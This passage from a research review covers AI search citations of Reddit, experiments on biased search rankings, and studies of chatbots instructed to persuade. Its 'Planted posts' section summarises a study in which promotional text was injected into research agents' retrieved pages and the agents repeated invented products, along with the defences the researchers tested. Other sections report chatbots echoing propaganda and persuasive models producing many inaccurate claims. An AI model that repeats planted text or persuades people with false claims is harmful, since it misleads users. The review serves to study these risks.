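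Even for a single model, the share of citations that go to Reddit can depend on how researchers run it. When Goyal and colleagues required the two OpenAI models to search, 7 of 4,170 citations (0.2%) went to Reddit. When search was optional, 11 of 762 (1.4%) did. The researchers also used OpenAI's interface for programmers, which may not draw on the same sources as the ChatGPT app. Citation shares also leave out answers written without a search. When search was optional, GPT-4o-mini searched for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20%, so most of their advice came from what they had learned in training.

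The shares can also change within days. In Profound's figures, Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fell from about 7% to about 1% in September 2025, then recovered to about 3%. According to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026), the tracking firm Promptwatch recorded another fall in August 2026, from 3.83% to 0.52%. Over the same period, Reddit citations fell by 11% in AI Overviews and by 31% in Google's AI Mode. Promptwatch suspects a change in how ChatGPT selects sources but cannot rule out a fault in its own data collection, and *Why Reddit's ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn't Fully Explained* (Southern, 2026) also treats the cause as unsettled. ChatGPT still cited Reddit in some answers. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* (Mohanadasan, 2026) describes a query for which six of ChatGPT's eight citations were to one subreddit.

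Profound's findings on votes also seem to conflict with those of the Reddit Answers audit. Profound reports that AI systems do not select posts for their upvotes, whereas Goyal and colleagues found score to be the strongest predictor of selection. Both could be right, because Goyal and colleagues ranked comments within each thread, and a comment with 12 upvotes can be the top comment in a quiet thread even if that is a low score for Reddit as a whole. Profound was also describing other products, which may not use Reddit's scores at all.

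On political questions, too, products differ in how much they rely on pages that outsiders can easily write or edit. For *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) collected 3,861 answers about American and Japanese parties from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. According to Zhang and colleagues' account of that study, between 7% and 30% of the cited sources were easy to modify. Mochizuki and Noguchi attribute the differences mainly to the web search step, not to how the models choose among the results. Telling the systems about a user's politics had little effect on the kinds of sources they cited.

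### Google's results, its AI Overviews and Gemini

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares systems that Google built on the same search engine, which is useful because the search step matters so much. The study ran 11,500 queries through Google in December 2025 and collected the ordinary first-page results, any AI Overview, and an answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash with search switched on. An AI Overview appeared for 51.5% of the queries in a representative sample from real users, and was more common for long queries and those phrased as questions.

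The researchers measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of shared pages by the number of distinct pages across both. A score of 1 means the lists contain the same pages, and 0 means they share none. The average was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini. Each system returned about nine pages, so a score of 0.18 means roughly three shared pages and 0.11 means roughly two.

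Chance variation doesn't explain such low overlap. When the researchers ran 100 of the queries twice, the lists from the two runs overlapped by 0.78 for ordinary search, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. But people who used different search engines were already seeing different pages before generated answers existed. On a related measure that gives more weight to the top of each list, Google's ordinary results overlapped less with Bing's (0.14) than with AI Overviews (0.23) or Gemini (0.21). Low overlap shows that users are seeing different sources, but it doesn't show that the new sources are worse.

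The top ordinary search result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in an AI Overview and 32.6% for the first source in Gemini. Both generative systems were less likely than ordinary search to use government and university sites, and more likely to use YouTube, which Google owns. Gemini never cited Facebook, Instagram or TikTok, which all block the crawler Google uses to collect material for Gemini. A technical setting or business decision can therefore determine whether a platform's posts reach an answer, regardless of their quality.

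In one set of political questions, Grossman and colleagues asked what each member of the US Congress, and each runner-up at the last election, was known for. An AI Overview appeared for 93.8% of these questions. About half of the sources had a credibility rating from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Among those, the share rated medium or low was 10.6% for ordinary search results, only slightly higher for AI Overviews at 11.4%, and 15.0% for Gemini.

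The other set contained 1,000 debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. Of the AI Overviews on these questions, 33.4% opened with a yes or no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Someone who reads only the first line of an AI Overview may therefore get a verdict, which a ranked list of search results doesn't give. Some of these Overviews went on to present both sides, though, and a "yes" to one of the other questions, whether the law should protect LGBT rights, may be uncontroversial for many readers. The large difference between the two Google products suggests that whether a generated answer opens with a verdict depends on how the company sets up each product.

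AI Overviews appeared for only 8.1% of queries about trending news, which may be a deliberate precaution. One overview listed Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that had not yet taken place. It cited several sources, but the claim appeared in only one of them, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

### Planted posts

That error required no planning, and neither did the best-known one of this kind, in which AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce after picking up an 11-year-old joke on Reddit. A reader of the original thread could have recognised the joke from its tone and the replies, but AI Overviews rewrote it as cooking advice.

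Zhang and colleagues, at Cornell Tech, tested what would happen if someone planted false text. They ran three open-source research agents on their 176 questions and intercepted the search results before the agents read them. Their software added a short promotion for an invented product or business to the agent's copy of a page, but only when the agent's own search had returned one of the pages they had chosen. They posted nothing online and left the real pages unchanged.

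With one altered page for each topic, the agents' searches returned that page in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. The final report cited it in 34% to 61% of runs and repeated the invented name in 22% to 37%. This last range estimates how often users would see the false recommendation. Zhang and colleagues give more prominence to a higher range, 38% to 51%, which covers only the runs where the page was returned and indicates how readily the agents accepted the false recommendation.

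The results varied greatly by topic. When the agent retrieved the altered page, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency appeared in at most 30%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model treated an unknown currency more cautiously. When they added the text to the end of a full Reddit thread, it made up less than 4% of everything the agent retrieved, but the invented name still appeared in 30% to 53% of the reports that could have included it. In a separate test of 460 questions about medical supplements and similar substances, 10% of one agent's reports named a compound that does not exist.

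These rates may not apply to the leading products of late 2026. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old, and the test did not account for moderators, who might have removed the text before a search engine found it. Zhang and colleagues could not run the experiment on commercial agents without changing the live web. OpenAI's agent cited so few user-generated pages that a planted comment would rarely have appeared among its sources, but Gemini's cited enough to make the risk more realistic.

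The simplest defence is to block user-generated sites. When Zhang and colleagues did this for one agent, it did not look for replacements, and the average number of pages it retrieved fell from 12.5 to 10.2. The reports' average score, assigned by a model, fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and the diversity of sources fell slightly. They still conclude that blocking degrades the reports, because the automatic grades mostly measured how well the agent wrote and could easily miss the loss of first-hand advice. This is plausible, since someone who wants to know how a company treats departing customers may learn more from a forum than from the company's website. But they measured only a small loss, and for questions about untested supplements many users would probably accept it.

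The more selective defences worked less well. One common filter removes text that a language model rates as improbable, but the planted passages were more fluent than ordinary forum posts, so the filter would have removed ordinary posts instead. Comparing finished reports did not help either, because a report with a planted recommendation closely resembled the version without it. Having a model check every retrieved page would have increased the number of model calls by 33% to 61%, or by 7% to 11% if it checked only user-generated pages. The researchers did not measure how many planted passages this check would catch. The agent that kept only the passages most relevant to each part of its report repeated the invented name least often, but still did so in 22% of runs.

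People have long tried to manipulate search engines too. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate of more than $80 billion a year for the search-optimisation industry, which tries to move clients' pages up the rankings. An advertiser who succeeds still has to persuade a user to click the link and trust the page. A comment on a popular thread benefits from the thread's existing ranking, and a research agent may then repeat its claim without the username, score or sceptical replies. The two practices overlap, however, because the agents in the experiment found their pages through Google. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Google also changed its algorithm to rank forums higher in ordinary search results, so planted comments can reach people who never use a chatbot.

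Moderators say this is already happening. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes how r/biohackers banned discussion of peptides, compounds that some people take as supplements, after companies flooded it with disguised advertising. Reddit replied that it has spent 20 years detecting spam and coordinated manipulation, and that it will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them. It added that attempts to influence chatbots can backfire when users notice them. Zhang, one of the Cornell researchers, told 404 Media that a moderator can hardly forbid a comment recommending a restaurant, and that wrong answers are more the AI companies' problem to solve.

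A chatbot may cite a page that was written by AI and contains no one's experience. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A tool that detects AI-written text classified about 16% of the cited pages as AI-generated. The tool can make mistakes, and such pages aren't necessarily false, but a user who follows a link to check a chatbot's claim may find only text written by another model.

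### Propaganda in chatbots and search engines

Governments also try to plant text for AI systems to find. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) described a Moscow-based network that published more than 3.6 million articles in a year, mainly to influence chatbots rather than human readers. Later in 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, found that chatbots were spreading false claims at twice the previous year's rate. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) explains that developers had given chatbots access to the web and made them less likely to decline a question. Neither finding shows whether people would have done better with a search engine.

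NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) compares chatbots with search engines. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral and the other assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access and to four search engines. They also recorded the AI summaries above the results on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo.

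The chatbots rejected the false stories about three quarters of the time. To compare them with search, NPR counted how often each system failed to challenge a story at all. The chatbots failed less often than the ordinary search results, while the AI summaries failed more often than those results. Google's summaries rejected most of the false stories, Bing's failed to reject most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions, so its users would often have seen only links.

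NPR's scoring was generous to the search engines. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the false story uncritically, so one accurate article at the bottom was enough for a pass, even though many users would never have opened it. That makes the chatbots' better result more convincing. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many answers marked as failures included useful context and links. Thirty questions in English are also too few to rank the products precisely. NPR notes separate research in which models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English.

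The chatbots did better even though they cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as the search engines listed them. Their answers sometimes pointed out where a claim had come from. ChatGPT, for example, warned that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to originate with Chinese state media. Reddit Answers tends to remove this kind of context when it rewrites a personal story as general advice. Other chatbot answers put the warning where few people would see it. Meta AI presented one false story as the reporting of a French magazine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could not find official confirmation.

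Two differences between the tests may explain why chatbots can resist a government's propaganda while a research agent repeats an advertisement for a product that doesn't exist. The NPR test used full commercial products, which are probably harder to fool than agents running on GPT-4o-mini. NewsGuard had also already investigated all 15 false stories, and the chatbots could search for reporting that contradicted them. In a working paper that NPR describes, Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. An invented dating app or supplement is an extreme case, because no journalist has had any reason to write that it doesn't exist.

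## Experiments on search rankings: how the order of links moves opinion

Audits show which pages and claims reach users, but not whether reading them changes anyone's mind. Researchers have tested this for ranked links by giving people the same pages in different orders and asking for their opinions before and after. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* by Epstein and Robertson (2015), the best-known work, reports five experiments in the United States and India. These and later experiments provide a baseline for judging chatbots' influence, because a slanted list of links could already influence people before AI wrote the answers.

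### Why the top of the list matters

Most people click near the top of the search results. Epstein and Robertson cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks in which the first result received 32.5% of them, the second 17.6%, and everything beyond the first page only 8.5%. Convenience explains some of this, but eye-tracking studies have found that people concentrate on the highest results even when lower ones are more relevant. They seem to take a high rank as a sign of quality.

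*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), a paper from Epstein's group, suggests that users learn to trust the top result because most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result is reliably correct. They then carry that trust over to questions with no single correct answer, such as which brand of guitar is best. Someone who searches for whether to confront a flatmate about unpaid rent may take the Reddit thread at the top of the results for the best advice available, when it is only the page that scored highest on Google's signals.

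### The search engine manipulation effect

Epstein and Robertson wanted participants with no existing preference, so in four of the experiments they asked Americans about the 2010 Australian election between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott. Participants read short biographies, rated the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to use a mock search engine called Kadoodle before answering the same questions again. Everyone got the same 30 real results, spread over five pages, but the order depended on their group. One group saw the pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last, another saw the reverse, and a control group saw a mixed order.

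The first three experiments took place in San Diego with 102 people each. The fourth repeated the third online with 2,100 people from all 50 states. For the fifth, the researchers recruited 2,150 undecided voters during India's 2014 national election and ranked the search results to favour Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. In some experiments, they disguised the bias by moving one result that favoured the other candidate onto the first page.

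They reported the outcome as "vote manipulation power":

vote manipulation power = (votes after − votes before) ÷ votes before

In the large American experiment, votes for whichever candidate the ranking favoured rose from 701 to 961, an increase of 37.1%. That percentage is relative to the original 701 votes, not to the number of participants. The two biased groups contained 1,400 people, so the favoured candidate's share rose from about 50% to 69%, or by 19 percentage points. The table gives both measures for all five experiments.

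| Experiment | People shown biased rankings | Votes for the favoured candidate | Vote manipulation power | Change in percentage points | Noticed the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. San Diego | 68 | 31 to 46 | 48.4% | 22.1 | 25% |
| 2. San Diego, bias lightly disguised | 68 | 30 to 49 | 63.3% | 27.9 | 15% |
| 3. San Diego, bias better disguised | 68 | 30 to 41 | 36.7% | 16.2 | 0% |
| 4. United States, online | 1,400 | 701 to 961 | 37.1% | 18.6 | 8.6% |
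| 5. India, during an election | 2,150 | 728 to 805 | 10.6% | 3.6 | 0.5% |

The paper's best-known claim is that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. The American results are well above 20%, but the Indian result comes close only if the researchers leave out 56 people who moved away from the favoured candidate. Leaving them out lowers the candidate's initial number of supporters from 728 to 672, keeps the final number at 805, and raises the result to 19.8%. Excluding people who moved in the opposite direction would make almost any treatment look stronger. Epstein and Robertson argue that a search company with detailed profiles of its users would not send biased rankings to such people, but they did not test whether anyone could identify them in advance.

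To turn these figures into an effect on the whole electorate's vote, Epstein and Robertson multiply the vote manipulation power by the share of voters who are online and the share of those who are undecided. If 80% are online, 10% of those are undecided and the power is 25%, a biased ranking could overturn a winning margin of up to 2 percentage points. With the 10.6% from India, the limit would be about 0.8 points. That could still decide a very close election, such as the one between Gillard and Abbott, where the margin was only 0.24%. But the calculation assumes that every undecided voter with internet access sees the biased results, which is unlikely.

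Few participants noticed the bias, although the researchers asked only whether anything about the rankings had "bothered" them, then looked for signs of awareness in their written comments. They kept the question vague to avoid suggesting bias, and they accept that it probably missed some people who had noticed. Noticing the bias didn't seem to reduce its effect. In the large American experiment, the vote manipulation power was 45.0% among the 120 people who noticed the bias and 36.3% among the rest. Epstein and Robertson suggest that awareness may even strengthen the effect, but with only 120 people in the first group, the difference could easily be chance.

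### Objections and Google's denial

Most of the American participants had barely heard of Gillard or Abbott, so nearly all they knew about them came from the pages they read in those few minutes. In the large online experiment, the effect was half as strong among people who knew the candidates better (19.3%, compared with 38.7%). It was smaller still in India, where participants knew the candidates well and were also exposed to a real campaign. The Indian result is therefore the best guide to a national election, though that experiment also measured what people said immediately after searching, not how they voted.

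Each of the five experiments also lasted a single sitting. Epstein and Robertson concede that the effect might wear off, perhaps within hours, but they expect weeks of biased results to strengthen it. *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)* (2025), also from Epstein's group, reports larger shifts after repeated exposure to content with the same bias. In an actual campaign, though, voters also see advertisements and news reports, and talk to friends who disagree.

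The experiments show what a biased ranking could do, not that a search company has deliberately produced one, though Epstein has accused Google of doing so. In *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections*, Epstein (2016) wrote that Google had probably been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25% of the world's national elections. The 2015 paper contains a similar figure for something else, which is that nearly 25% of national elections are won by margins under 3%. Someone might be able to tip elections that close, but the figure is not evidence that anyone has. In *America's Digital Shield*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Epstein (2023) said that Google had shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton in 2016.

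Soon after the 2015 paper appeared, Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, wrote in Politico Magazine that the company had never re-ranked results to manipulate users' opinions. Epstein responds in part that intention doesn't matter. If an algorithm ranks pages by popularity, a candidate who is slightly ahead may rise in the results, win more supporters as a result, and rise further. He has also recruited volunteers whose computers record what Google shows them, including 2,742 voters in ten swing states in 2022. Such records could show that results favoured one side, but not why, or how many votes changed because of it. His point about intention is more convincing, and it applies equally to a chatbot that nobody designed to take sides.

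### Does order persuade, or only decide what people read?

In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) found the same effect outside elections, with biased results moving undecided people's opinions on non-political topics. But experiments of this design don't show why. People might give more weight to whatever they read first, or they might read mostly one side because they never reach the lower-ranked results.

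In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these explanations. They analysed the answers of 364 people with mild opinions on questions such as whether zoos should exist. Each person saw one page of ten results, five for each side, and only the order varied. In the most biased version, all five results for one side came first. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on the page, so they had time to look at both sides.

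The order of the links made no significant difference to how far people's opinions moved, whether it was mixed or biased. Overall, 70% changed their answer by at least one point on a seven-point scale. The pages they opened seemed to matter more than the order. The larger the share of supporting pages among those a person opened, the more supportive that person became, with a correlation of 0.34. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people chose their own pages, and someone already becoming more supportive of zoos may have opened more pages in favour of them.

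The null result is also less clear than it looks, because the main analysis measured the size of each person's change in opinion and ignored its direction. It could therefore miss a ranking that turned a one-point move against zoos into a one-point move in favour. When Draws and colleagues compared directions in the most biased version, people who saw the supporting results first had become 0.50 points more supportive on average, while those who saw the opposing results first had become 0.17 points less supportive. They had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory. It fits the idea that rankings change opinion mainly by affecting which pages people read. If so, a search engine could prevent much of the effect by putting both sides on the first page and encouraging people to open more results.

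### Featured snippets and single answers

Since 2014, Google has shown a box above some results, now called a featured snippet, that gives one short answer and often a link to its source. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) cite a study of 112 million searches in which a snippet lowered the first result's share of clicks from 26.0% to 19.6%. They also describe an experiment in which a box with clearer information about vaccination left people better informed and less sceptical, so a single answer can improve users' beliefs as well as distort them.

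In their own three experiments, the researchers returned to the Gillard and Abbott election, this time with 1,736 Americans. The first tested whether a biased box would strengthen the effect of links with the same bias. Across the two experiments with boxes, the researchers attributed shifts of up to 38.6% to a box, and they found that a box could also shorten searches and reduce clicks on the links. The third experiment had no links, only spoken answers from a simulated Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. One biased answer shifted preferences by more than 40%, and several answers with the same bias shifted them by more than 65%.

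The simulated Alexa is the closest this research comes to a chatbot, but the experiment has the same weaknesses as the earlier work, including candidates the participants hardly knew. The answer boxes were also exceptionally blunt, and one began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate". Real products usually give more cautious answers about politicians, though in the audit by Grossman and colleagues, a third of the AI Overviews on debatable questions opened with a yes or no.

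*From SERPs to Sound* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a search results page with a single answer in the form of an AI-generated podcast. The 483 American participants got both on the same topic, such as gun control or obesity, some starting with the page and others with the podcast. After seeing only the results page, people given a slanted order of links did not differ significantly in opinion from those given a mixed order. After hearing only the podcast, people given a supportive one shifted 0.64 points further in favour of the proposition, on a seven-point scale, than those given a balanced one. The true difference could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a point, and a podcast against the proposition had no significant effect at this stage.

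The podcasts may have had more effect than the results pages because they were more one-sided, rather than because a voice persuades better than a list. The slanted results pages still contained five links for each side, whereas the researchers had told the podcast software to focus on sources from one side. Wang and colleagues also report that people who started with the podcast changed their attitudes more overall. In their analysis, this came mainly from a difference in participants' initial attitudes, which the order of page and podcast cannot have caused. About 41% of participants ended with the attitude they had started with.

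### Searching in ordinary life

Participants in these experiments searched when and how the researchers told them to. Robertson, a co-author of the 2015 paper, later recorded ordinary searches with Green and colleagues (*Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, 2023). Around the 2018 and 2020 elections, several hundred Americans installed a browser extension that saved the results Google showed them. The researchers also collected the links these users followed and the other sites they visited. They scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans).

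An earlier version of the paper, *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (2022), reports the gap in news partisanship between strong Republicans and strong Democrats. In 2018 the gap was 0.06 in the results Google showed them, 0.11 in the results they followed, and 0.21 in all the news they visited. In 2020 the gaps were 0.04, 0.10 and 0.13. Google thus showed the two groups fairly similar sites, and they chose more partisan ones. The small differences in what they saw came largely from their age, other personal characteristics and search terms.

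This is good evidence against the idea that Google's personalisation shows partisans very different results, although Tech Policy Press notes that the samples were tiny compared with Google's user base. It doesn't settle Epstein's accusation, because a ranking that favoured one candidate for everyone would create no gap between the groups. The researchers also didn't measure whether what people read changed their opinions.

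Searching online to check a story can mislead people if the results are poor. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, tested the common advice to look up a doubtful story online. They selected popular news articles soon after publication and had six professional fact-checkers rate them. In the first of five experiments, encouraging people to search raised the share of false or misleading articles they rated as true by 5.7 percentage points. In the next three, people judged an article before and after searching, and the rise was between 6.6 and 7.1 points, even when they searched months after publication. In the fifth, where participants had to use Google, the rise was 10.7 points.

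The search results appear to explain the increase. In the fifth experiment, belief in false stories rose among people for whom at least 10% of the results came from unreliable news sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones. Because the researchers did not assign people to good or bad results, some other difference between the groups could be responsible. The results also depended on what people typed. Searches that used a false article's headline or web address returned at least one unreliable site 77% of the time, compared with 21% for other searches. One article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches containing that phrase returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did. This resembles the "narrow search effect", in which people's search terms bring back results that fit what they already believe.

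Searching also raised belief in true stories, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. Since most of the news people read is true, advising them to search could still do more good than harm. But the gain for true stories was smaller or absent when people had already judged the article once, and it was inconsistent for stories from mainstream outlets. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports a more encouraging result. Its 104 participants found misleading videos less credible after searching. The difference may be due to how many corrections were available to find.

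Rieger, Draws and Maxwell describe search engines as gatekeepers of information. A ranking selects and orders pages that other people have written, apart from any places near the top that advertisers have bought. If Google puts a Reddit thread first, more people will read it, but the ranking does not change the thread's wording and cannot reply to readers who disagree with the thread.

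## Experiments with chatbots told to persuade

Researchers have usually measured how far a conversation with a chatbot can move people's opinions by telling a model to argue for one side and asking participants what they thought before and after.

### How the experiments work

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments of this kind, with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, chatted with a model by text, and then rated the opinion again. The researchers chose a position and instructed the model to persuade participants of it. Participants could stop after two turns, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

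If the people who talked to the model finish with an average rating of 61 and the control group finishes with 51, the effect is 10 points. Comparing each person's two ratings would be less reliable, because people may answer a question differently the second time even without any persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues call these units percentage points, but they are points on the agreement scale, so an effect of 10 does not mean that one person in ten changed sides.

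The average effect across all the versions the researchers tested was 9.4 points, and 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. However, they paid everyone to take part, and doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-heavy political argument with a chatbot in their own time.

Opinions about famous politicians seem harder to change. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), models argued for election candidates in three countries. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people discussed Kamala Harris or Donald Trump with a model. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the conversations moved people by a couple of points out of 100, more than he would expect from a campaign advertisement. The effect was large for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics,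 which voters had probably thought about less. Biased search rankings also had less effect on people who already knew the candidates, so prior knowledge may limit both kinds of influence. The participants in the chatbot experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results might be different in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

### Conversation compared with fixed text

Hackenburg and colleagues also gave some participants a 200-word persuasive message written by the same model instead of a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved them by 2.94 points more. The researchers report this as a 41% increase, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. GPT-4.5's message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them by 3.60 points more, a 52% increase.

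The short message alone had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, so a large part of a chatbot's persuasive power does not depend on its ability to reply. The web pages people find through search are also fixed text, so someone who reads one well-argued page might change their mind nearly as much as someone who debates a chatbot.

A model wrote the message to persuade, and participants could read only its one-sided case, whereas someone using a search engine can open several pages that disagree with one another. The conversations also took longer and gave participants more to read than the message did, so the extra three points or so may have come from additional arguments and not from the exchange itself.

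One month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. Chen and colleagues found that 57% of their immigration chatbot's effect remained after five weeks.

### What makes a model more persuasive

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models the same post-training, each tenfold increase in the computing power used for pretraining added 1.83 points. Post-training could make a bigger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the researchers believe the two were the same size.

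The researchers also tried to train models to persuade. Having them imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations made almost no difference. Training a version of GPT-4o to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion worked better. At every turn, the system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3, and made a model with only 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o.

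The predictor works much like a preference model, but predicts changes of opinion instead of ratings. A preference model trained on Reddit votes might also make an assistant more persuasive, if voters reward convincing comments, but these experiments did not test that.

Tailoring arguments to each participant, which people often worry chatbots will do, made them only slightly more persuasive on these political issues. In some conversations the model knew the participant's initial rating and the reasons for it, and in others the researchers had trained it on data that included people's age, gender and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

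What the models said made more difference. The researchers assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or giving facts and evidence. Telling the models to use facts had the largest effect, at 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than the simple instruction, as did "deep canvassing", in which campaigners ask people about their own experiences and listen without judging.

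Conversations with more checkable claims were also more persuasive, by about 0.30 points for each additional claim. When told to use facts, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other strategies.

Many of the extra claims were wrong. A model with web search checked 466,769 claims from all the experiments and rated 81% accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But telling the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The false claims did not seem to make the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its accuracy fell slightly and its effect on opinions did not increase. Perhaps a model that has to supply dozens of facts runs out of true ones that support its side.

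Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the best model, instructions and training would produce an effect of 15.9 points. Conversations of this kind averaged 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate.

### Chatbots against skilled humans

Campaigns and charities already employ people to persuade the public. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots are better at it. They ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The first three used ten British policy proposals, and the chatbots were given the same instruction to use facts as in the earlier work. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a chatbot. The human persuaders could not paste in text, which stopped them from using AI but also from preparing replies in advance.

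| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Effect of the humans, in points | Extra effect of the chatbots, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online survey workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 survey workers | Best performers among 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
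| 56 competitive debaters, including 4 world champions | Chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The chatbots were more persuasive than all four human groups, even though the best debaters, canvassers and tournament winners could each win £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. The result may not apply to in-person conversations or to persuasion by people we already trust, such as friends or doctors.

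The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up. For eight hours, 43 of them used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said at any point. They began to write longer messages with more facts, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was only 1.0 point and could have been chance. Their gap with the AI shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. (These gaps compare people and chatbots within the same experiment, whereas the table combines the chatbots' results from three.)

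In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies averaging 54 words, while the chatbots produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the chatbots to about 55 words and 92 seconds per reply, the gap closed. The difference between the chatbots and the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about ±1.7 points.

The chatbots' advantage over people therefore seems to come from how much they can write in a short time. They may not have the same advantage over search results, because people who write web pages don't have to reply on the spot.

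In September 2026 the researchers asked participants for their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation with a chatbot can therefore have an effect that lasts most of a year, but a very small one. The follow-up did not test whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

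### From opinions to signatures and donations

The fourth experiment measured donations. Canvassers from AppcoUK, a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. The model had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. Compared with a control group that had discussed something else, people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more.

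The AI's effect was more than three times the canvassers', but the ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Participants were also giving from a bonus they had just received, which is probably easier than giving from savings. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on donations.

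In the April 2026 petition study, also led by Hackenburg, signing took more effort. Participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. These are shares of people, unlike the points on the agreement scale. In the first experiment, participants were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to keep a donation with the organisation when they could switch it to another charity.

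Persuading people that a petition was right and getting them to sign it seemed to require different things. The two effects had a near-zero correlation in the first experiment, and this held in the second, which compared eight strategies and found a correlation of only 0.18, also not statistically distinguishable from zero. Giving facts about the issue was the best strategy for changing opinions in earlier work and among the best here, but it increased signatures the least of the eight, by 16.2 percentage points. Combining all the other strategies increased them the most, by 23.7 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act, and asking for a small commitment before a larger one, also did well.

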